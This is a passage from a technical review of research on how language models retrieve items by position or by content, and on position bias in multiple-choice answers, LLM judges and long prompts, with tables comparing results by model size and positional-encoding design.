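For Gemma 2 2B, the ratio of positional to content-based retrieval is 26.2 / (16.9 + 23.6) = 0.65. A ratio of 1 would mean that positional retrieval accounts for as many answers as the two content-based kinds together.

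Enouen and Galhotra studied architecture and did not analyse the ratio by model size. The table sorts their figures by size for every family with more than one model. The last column gives the ratio recalculated from their percentages, with every unclassified answer counted as positional.

| Family | Positional ratio | Ratio with unclassified answers counted as positional |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B, 32B, 72B) | 0.82, 1.28, 1.27, 1.85 | 1.90, 2.46, 2.25, 2.74 |
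| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 0.59, 1.05 | 1.27, 2.08 |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.65, 0.67, 0.98 | 1.41, 1.25, 1.73 |
| Qwen 3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B) | 0.72, 0.82, 0.92, 0.86 | 2.11, 2.00, 2.03, 1.71 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 0.48, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.08, 0.68, 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 (2B, 4B, 12B, 31B) | 0.28, 0.38, 0.31, 0.38 | 0.59, 0.65, 0.47, 0.64 |

In the first four families, the largest model has a higher ratio than the smallest. Llama 3.1 gives the cleanest comparison, because both of its models were trained on the same amount of text. The ratio falls steadily with model size only in Gemma 3, and Gemma 4 shows no trend.

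With 29,000 answers per model, chance variation in the prompts shifts a ratio like 0.65 by only about 0.01. But each size has only one trained model, and training with another random seed might have produced a different ratio.

The unclassified answers matter most for Qwen 3, where they make up 43% of the total at 1.7 billion parameters and 30% at 14 billion. If all of them were near misses, Qwen 3 would rely less on position as it grows. The rises in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and the fall in Gemma 3 appear either way.

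Some of the rise may come from greater precision. In Qwen 2.5, exact positional answers rise from 27.6% in the smallest model to 46.0% in the largest, while unclassified answers fall from 36.4% to 21.9%, as we would expect if larger models turned near misses into exact answers. But precision can't explain all of the rise, because content-based answers also fall, from 33.6% to 24.8%.

In Gemma 3, the share of positional answers hardly changes with model size (22.4%, 21.9% and 20.9%). The ratio falls because reflexive answers, which follow a pointer to the answer, rise from 23.7% to 42.5%, while unclassified answers fall by half.

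Patching too late could explain part of that growth, and Enouen and Galhotra show layer-by-layer results only for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

Cases in which patching had no effect weaken some of the other comparisons. Patching had no effect on 40% of the answers in Gemma 4 12B, so that model's ratio is based on little more than half of its answers. In Llama 3.1, the share of such cases rises from 8% at 8 billion parameters to 15% at 70 billion.

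All 22 models also went through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. The tuning and the training text differ between families, and Enouen and Galhotra point out that the data affect which kinds of retrieval a model learns. The ratios of models with seven to nine billion parameters range from 0.53 to 1.28, so models of similar size can differ more than the smallest and largest members of one family do.

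### Positional encoding separates the models more clearly

The 13 models that apply RoPE in the same way in every layer have ratios of 0.59 or more. The nine hybrids, which vary the encoding between layers, have ratios of 0.53 or less. Positional retrieval is the most common of the three kinds in all 13 standard RoPE models, while one of the content-based kinds is the most common in every hybrid. Gemma 2 27B has a ratio of 0.98 and Gemma 3 27B has a ratio of 0.34, although they have the same developer and the same number of parameters.

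The separation holds for the pooled results but not for every task, and it depends on leaving out the unclassified answers. SmolLM3, a hybrid with three billion parameters, has a ratio of 0.49, but 41% of its answers are unclassified. Counting those as positional raises its ratio to 1.56, which is higher than the ratios of three of the standard RoPE models counted the same way.

The hybrids differ in how they encode position. Command R7B and SmolLM3 have some NoPE layers. Gemma 3 uses RoPE in every layer, but most of its dimension pairs rotate more slowly in the global layers, which attend to the whole text, than in the local ones. Gemma 4 also leaves some pairs in its global layers unrotated.

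Slow rotation alone does not make a model rely on content. All layers of Qwen 2.5 use the same slow setting as Gemma 3's global layers, yet Qwen 2.5 72B has the highest ratio of all. Slow rotation might still favour content, since Urrutia and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models, content-based heads mainly used slow rotations, while positional heads tended to use moderately fast ones.

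NoPE layers may not be enough either. Enouen and Galhotra briefly tested three models that replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which update a running summary of the text. One of these, Granite 4.0-H 1B, has no positional encoding in its remaining attention layers, yet its ratio is 0.60, just inside the range of the standard RoPE models. Nearly half of its answers were unclassified, so it may retrieve items in some other way.

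### The same model with three encodings

To isolate the effect of the encoding from other differences between model families, Enouen and Galhotra used small models that Qiao and colleagues had trained for another study. These models all have 665 million parameters, 30 layers and the same training settings. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens with texts of up to 16,000 tokens, then on another 5 billion with texts up to twice as long.

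In the first design, every layer is global and uses RoPE. In the second, half the layers are local, with a window of 128 tokens, and all layers still use RoPE. The third is the same as the second, except that its global layers don't use RoPE.

Enouen and Galhotra patched the models on the task of finding an object's box, using 10,000 samples per model. They also trained probes on the vectors at the boxes, one to predict a box's place in the list and one to predict the object in it. The probe results below are for the first stage of training.

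| Design | Ratio after first stage | Ratio after second stage | Probe accuracy for place | Probe accuracy for object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers global, with RoPE | 0.30 | 0.26 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Half local, RoPE in all layers | 0.40 | 0.27 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Half local with RoPE, half global with NoPE | 0.14 | 0.13 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Local layers alone do not reduce the ratio. Removing RoPE from the global layers as well cuts it to about half that of the first design. Since the designs have the same size and training, this comparison is much stronger evidence than the one between families that positional encoding affects the ratio.

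The probe results suggest a reason, since retrieval by place depends on ordering identifiers. In the third design, the layers with positional encoding attend to only 128 tokens at a time, and the layers that attend to the whole list have no positional encoding. Place is therefore harder to read from the vectors, while information about the object is intact. Enouen and Galhotra propose that the model learns to depend on content because its record of place is less reliable. The probe results fit this explanation but do not establish it, and the probes still predict a box's place far more accurately than the 5% expected from guessing.

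The explanation also predicts a stronger shift when the window is small compared with the training texts, but nobody has tested this. It fits some hybrids better than others. Among the larger hybrids, only Command R7B combines local RoPE layers with global NoPE layers. Its window of 4,096 tokens can hold a whole list of 20 short sentences, so any difficulty in recording position would have to come from training on longer texts. In Gemma 3, even the global layers have RoPE, so its low ratio needs at least a partly different explanation.

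The small models' ratios come from a single task that strongly favours lexical retrieval, so they are not comparable with those in the table of families. The standard RoPE model's ratio of 0.30 is therefore not evidence that small models rely less on position than large ones.

The second stage of training lowered the ratio in all three designs, most in the second design. This looks like a small shift towards content as training continued, but the texts also became longer at the same point, which could equally explain the drop.

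### What the encoding changes in practice

The content-oriented design did better overall on RULER, a set of 13 tests on long texts. After the first stage of training, it scored 58.3, compared with 47.1 for the model that uses RoPE in every layer. The gains came mostly from questions with several answers. The score rose from 35.0 to 80.8 when one key had several values scattered through the text, and from 35.0 to 85.7 when the question asked about several keys at once.

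The order reversed when the model had to pick out one key among similar ones. Enouen and Galhotra hid four keys in a long text. Each key was made of four hyphenated words and paired with a seven-digit number, and the model had to return the number for one of them. The keys shared up to three words, which made them harder to tell apart.

| Words shared by all four keys | All layers global, with RoPE | Half local, RoPE in all layers | Half local with RoPE, half global with NoPE |
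|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 90.8% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 60.2% | 52.6% |

Enouen and Galhotra attribute this trade-off to the shift towards content, since matching by content finds everything relevant but confuses similar keys. The link between the ratio and these errors is less certain than the scores. Retrieval by position also has to recognise the right key first, so it can confuse similar keys too.

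The design in the middle column is a further difficulty because its ratio is at least as high as the first design's, yet it also does worse on similar keys. After the second stage, about half of its errors contained none of the four numbers and were mostly repetitive text, which suggests a different kind of failure. Most errors in the third design gave the number of a wrong key. That was also true of the first design, but it made fewer such errors.

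The positional ratio describes how a model retrieves an item. Either method can be more accurate, depending on the question, so a lower ratio does not in general mean a better model.

### Previous-token heads in larger models

The most direct test of the popular claim would be to apply Urrutia and colleagues' swap scores to models of many sizes throughout their training. The team suggests tracking larger models this way but leaves it to future work. Other studies have followed particular kinds of attention head in Pythia models during training.

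Heads that attend to the previous token are among the simplest positional heads. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked them in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds for each size. At each of 16 checkpoints, he gave the models sentences from ten stories and calculated each head's average attention to the previous token. He used the highest average among a model's heads as the measure for that model.

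This value rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in all four sizes. In larger models, it began to rise earlier, climbed more steeply and reached a higher peak, so they developed this positional mechanism sooner and more strongly than smaller models did.

The higher peak may be partly due to the number of heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has only 24, so the larger model has many more chances to produce one extreme head. A strong previous-token head is also weak evidence about the balance between position and content across the whole model, since content-based induction heads depend on previous-token heads too.

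### Following a clue when it moves

Rivière and Trott's (2025) study of ambiguous words, *Start Making Sense(s)*, points more toward the popular claim. It looked for attention heads that help Pythia models tell "marinated lamb" from "friendly lamb". The clue to the meaning of "lamb" is the word directly before it, so a head that always attends to the previous token would find the clue regardless of what that word means.

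To separate the two possibilities, the researchers inserted words such as "kind of" between the clue and the noun. In Pythia-14M, two heads had begun attending strongly to the clue as the model improved during training. After the insertion, one still attended to the clue, while the other mostly attended to "of", the token now next to the noun. In Pythia-410M, several heads in different layers kept attending to the clue. Some also attended to it when it was a verb instead of an adjective, which neither head in the smaller model did.

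This fits the idea that larger models depend less on a fixed position, but it compares two models with very different numbers of heads. The larger one might contain more flexible heads simply because it has more heads of every kind. It also may not need them. When Rivière and Trott disabled the six heads in Pythia-410M that responded most consistently to the clue, the model's ability to separate the meanings barely changed, and there was no measurable effect in the layer that separated them best.

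In the small model Pythia-14M, the order of events contradicts the popular account. Early in training, disabling the head that followed the clue did the most damage. The positional head, which attended to the previous token, became more important as training went on, and disabling it eventually did more damage than disabling the clue-following head. This result involves only two heads, so it is a counterexample rather than evidence of a general trend.

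### Replacing heads with fixed patterns

Another way to measure dependence on position is to stop attention heads from responding to content and see how much worse the model becomes. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, using two sizes each of BERT and the related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They replaced each head's attention weights with their average over many texts, so the weights no longer depended on the words. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors for each of six language tasks.

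Performance fell by only 8% on average when every head had fixed weights, and hardly at all when half the heads did. Models that had originally performed better lost more when all their heads had fixed weights. This supports a link between ability and content-dependent attention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in design and training. Some tasks also need little content-dependent attention. For example, the smaller RoBERTa identified parts of speech equally well with fixed weights.

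Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, made a similar replacement in models that generate text from left to right. Halfway through training, they selected the heads whose attention varied least from text to text and gave them a fixed pattern. The weight that token i puts on an earlier token j, or on itself, is proportional to

exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

Here α contains a preference for each position in the text and ρ a preference for each distance, and neither depends on the words. The values stay trainable, so the heads still pass on information about the words at those positions.

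The researchers then continued training and compared each model with an unmodified version. These are the increases in perplexity for texts of 8,000 tokens:

| Heads with a fixed pattern | 124 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.58% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.06% | 2.03% |

An eightfold increase in size made almost no difference, although the larger model also trained on eight times as much text. If larger models needed content-dependent attention in more of their heads, the drop in performance should have grown. The larger model was trained only once, so the comparison cannot rule out a small effect.

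Fixing heads halfway through training does little harm partly because the model can then adapt. When Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of the heads in the smaller model only after training had ended, perplexity on texts of 4,000 tokens rose by 8.2%, compared with about 0.7% when they fixed them halfway through. The finished model was therefore using some of the variation in those heads, even though it could learn to do without it.

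The selected heads also tended to spread their attention widely. Nearly even attention counts as both kinds, so the number of heads a model can do without in this way is not the number of positional heads it has.

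## Position effects in answers from small and large models

A model's answer can change when the same options, documents or candidates appear in a different order. Users can notice this position bias, but they cannot see how the model retrieves an item. The bias is separate from retrieval by place in a list, which can find the right item in any order. Early tests found large effects. *GYROval* (2026) recounts that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported performance losses of 13% to 75% when they reordered the options of multiple-choice questions.

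### Three measures

- Placement range: researchers put the correct option first in every question, then second, and so on. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy.
- Flip rate: the share of questions for which the model chooses a different option, judged by its text, in at least one of the orders tested.
- Accuracy by place: how often the model answers correctly when the passage it needs is at the start, in the middle or at the end of a long prompt.

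When answer options are reordered, a model can pick a different option while giving the same letter every time. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four orders they tried, although A was "heat" in only one of them.

The first two measures can disagree. Suppose a model answers four questions with two options each, once with the correct option first and once with it second:

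| Question | Correct option first | Correct option second | Flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | no |
| 2 (model always picks the first option) | right | wrong | yes |
| 3 (model always picks the second option) | wrong | right | yes |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 2 of 4 |

The placement range is zero even though half the answers flip. If the model also picked the first option in question 3, the flip rate would stay the same, but accuracy would be 75% in one column and 25% in the other.

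Real models show the same pattern. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters on questions about videos, presenting the answer options in ten orders. The models changed their answers on 54% of the questions, while the scores on each test moved by at most 5.8 points. Trying more orders reveals more of these changes, or flips, so flip rates from different studies are hard to compare. In a subset of their tests, Ok and colleagues found an average flip rate of 38% with four orders and 47% with all 24.

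### Option order and model size

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five sizes of Qwen 3 with much larger models on about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the placement range in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer |
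|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 (1.6 trillion) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale significantly reduces position bias. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but the direct answers show no steady improvement among the larger models, and the 235-billion-parameter model has nearly twice the range of the 8-billion one. The 30B and 235B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so total size is an imperfect measure of scale.

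Within the Qwen family, only the step-by-step column falls steadily as model size increases. Asking for reasoning reduces the range more than most increases in size do. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek V3.2's answers when Li and colleagues turned on its long reasoning mode.

The trend is also uneven in other languages. With step-by-step answers in Arabic, the range was 10.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 29.5 for the 32-billion one and 1.3 for the 235-billion one.

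Some flips have nothing to do with order. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions in four orders, then repeated the first order:

| Model | Flip rate over four orders | Two runs in the same order disagree | Two runs in different orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

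Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer measurably more often when the order changed than when it received the same prompt again. Without the repeated run for comparison, all the changed answers would have looked like position bias.

### Better use of content or greater certainty

A model that flips less may be paying more attention to what the options say. It may also just find the questions easier. Every flip produces at least one wrong answer, so an accurate model has little room to flip. With K options, each shown once in every place, and average accuracy A,

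flip rate ≤ K(1 − A)

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions cannot have a flip rate above 20%. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B flipped on only 0.9% of the questions in a three-option sentiment test, but its accuracy was 99.4%, so its flip rate could not have exceeded 1.8%.

Ok and colleagues examined this limit in 41 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 tests. Models that were more accurate on a test flipped much less on it, with a rank correlation of −0.95. To see how much of this the limit explains, they divided each flip rate by its maximum. Where the limit applied, this ratio was almost unrelated to accuracy among tests with the same number of options. The low flip rates of very accurate models are therefore about what the limit alone would produce.

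The limit has no effect below 75% accuracy on four-option tests. The correlation between accuracy and flips was still −0.88 there, so more accurate models flip less for some other reason as well. The correlation also held when Ok and colleagues measured accuracy on different questions or tests from those used to measure flips.

Uncertainty is probably part of why a model's answers to some questions change when the options are reordered. In a typical test, the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options distinguished a question whose answer changed from one whose answer stayed the same about 85% of the time. It still did so 76% of the time among questions the model got wrong in every order, where accuracy cannot explain the difference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that position bias was concentrated in choices between options the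 model valued almost equally.

This doesn't rule out better use of content, because a model that understands the options well should also be more certain. But answers can become more stable without much improvement in understanding. When Ok and colleagues combined each answer with the one from the reversed order, the flip rate fell and accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model consistently chose the same wrong option rose by 6.2 points.

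To separate the two explanations, a study would need to compare small and large models on questions that are equally difficult for both. Li and colleagues compare sizes without controlling for accuracy, while Ok and colleagues control for accuracy but do not report flip rates by size. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tested models on human illusions about time and found the largest position bias in the smallest model of each open family. The smaller models also gave more noncommittal answers, which fits the certainty explanation.

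### Judging pairs of answers

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. If the judge prefers whichever answer comes first, swapping the answers reverses its verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when this happens, one verdict is right and the other wrong, so the judge's average accuracy can be the same in both orders.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) had models judge each pair of answers in both orders, then measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Small and low-cost models generally had the largest differences. Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini models, so comparing the two is only a rough guide to the effect of size. The measure also misses position effects that cancel out,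 as when a model favors the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

Newer models do not always judge more consistently than older ones. On a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 142 order-dependent verdicts from DeepSeek V4 Flash, 329 from GPT-4o mini and 908 from Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of those 908 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders.

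Tests of position effects in judges also need a repeated run as a baseline. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges changed some verdicts when given identical input again. Swapping the order of the answers had no clear effect on how often verdicts changed. However, the answers came from models of unequal quality, so the test could have missed a position effect between answers closer in quality.

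### Long prompts

In long prompts, models often find information more easily at the beginning or end than in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". In the best-known early test, GPT-3.5's score fell by more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle.

Li and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 20 documents, placing the one that contained the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. For the Qwen 3 models, the gap between the best and worst positions, averaged over four languages, was 8.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 4.1 at 8 billion, 3.3 at 32 billion and 3.2 at 235 billion. It was 4.1 points for DeepSeek V4 and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement again came between the two smallest models. With 500 questions per language, two points is only ten questions, so the differences among the larger models may be due to chance.

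Other tests disagree about size:

- *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Both lost information in the middle while the prompt filled up to half of the maximum length. In longer prompts, they did worst on information near the start.
- *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) gave models nine positive film reviews and one negative one. The negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, at all four model sizes tested.
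- *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) moved a block of worked examples around the prompt. Ten models, including Llama 3 versions from 1 to 70 billion parameters, did better with the examples early on, but this preference weakened with size.
- *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) offered models up to 160 candidates. As the list grew, their choices shifted towards the start, most strongly in smaller models.

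Training can reduce the problem without changing the model's size. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that Hunyuan-A13B became better at retrieving information from the middle of long texts as it trained on more of them.

### Where position bias comes from

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace part of the bias to the causal mask. Take three tokens, and suppose each one spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, the third token receives a third of its information from each. In the second layer, it attends to the same three places, but the vector at place 2 is now half made up of token 1. The first token's share therefore grows with every layer:

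| Layers | Share from token 1 | Share from token 2 | Share from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Wu and colleagues proved that, with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, even when attention depends on content.

Positional encoding can pull the other way. With a penalty of m per token of distance, as in ALiBi, the influence of a token x places back after t + 1 layers is roughly proportional to

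C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

C(t + x, x) is the number of routes by which information can travel x places in t + 1 layers. It grows with distance while the exponential shrinks, and the product of the two peaks at about x = t / (e^m − 1). For m = 0.5, the peak is about 15 tokens back after 11 layers and 31 tokens back after 21. The peak therefore moves towards earlier tokens as layers are added and towards recent ones as the penalty gets stronger. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect if the model relies on RoPE's slow rotations.

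In small attention-only networks, Wu and colleagues confirmed that extra layers increase the bias towards early items. They saw the lost-in-the-middle pattern only when the training data placed the answers at the beginning or end.

Their theory leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's own vector from layer to layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes them and finds that the first token need not end up with all the influence, which can be strong at both ends of the input and weak in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports this U-shape in untrained Qwen 2 and GPT-2 networks, with or without RoPE. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) instead attributes the bias to training tasks that require some information from far back and some from the recent text. These explanations are compatible, since training can strengthen or weaken a bias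 that the architecture already has.

In the tests with worked examples and long candidate lists, larger models favoured early text less strongly than small ones did. The causal mask alone should make larger models favour it more, because they usually have more layers. Training or some other difference between small and large models must therefore outweigh the effect of depth.

A preference for particular letters also influences models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When Ok and colleagues corrected for each model's preferred letters, the answers that changed were spread more evenly across the letters, but the flip rate hardly changed. Letter preference therefore helps determine which option a model picks when its answer changes, while uncertainty has more to do with whether the answer changes.

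### Planted cues in the prompt

Larger models may be more vulnerable to a different kind of shortcut. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four worked examples and added a meaningless cue, such as "This is a shortcut", to the examples that had one label. They then added the cue to test items with a different label, so a model that followed the cue would get them wrong.

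The table shows the results for OPT, a family of models from Meta, when the cue was a sentence.

| Model | Film reviews: original accuracy | Film reviews: points lost | Product reviews: original accuracy | Product reviews: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1% | 21.8 | 90.1% | 49.8 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1% | 27.4 | 89.3% | 58.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5% | 23.6 | 89.0% | 49.2 |
| OPT 13B | 96.0% | 33.7 | 92.3% | 34.6 |

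Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such cues. The largest model lost the most accuracy on film reviews but the least on product reviews. When the cue was a single word, it lost the most on three of four datasets. The smallest GPT-2 model seemed resistant on some tests, but its accuracy was already at chance without the cue. Tang and colleagues did not control for these differences in accuracy without the cue.

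Following the cue also takes some ability, because the model has to notice the pattern in a few examples. The examples fit both a rule based on the cue and a rule based on meaning, and nothing in the prompt rules out the cue-based one. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a task on which larger models did worse because correctly labelled examples suggested the wrong rule. In every example, a good bet won and a bad bet lost, so a model could learn to judge bets by their outcome instead of their odds.

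The five-example results of Li and colleagues suggest the opposite. The examples raised the placement range of Qwen 3 1.7B from 15.3 to 56.9 points but slightly lowered that of the 8-billion-parameter model. However, the examples contained no planted cue, and the study does not isolate the cause of the increase.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested planted hints such as "I believe the answer is B" on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They controlled for accuracy by counting harmful hints only on questions that the model got right without a hint. The two models come from different families, so the study does not isolate the effect of size.

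Gupta and colleagues then trained the models to give the same answer with and without a hint. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to discount hints rather than distinguish correct ones from wrong ones. The training always placed the hint before the question, and its effect depended on the hint's position. One method removed 82% of Llama's harmful hint-following when the hint came before the answer options but only 17% when it came after them.
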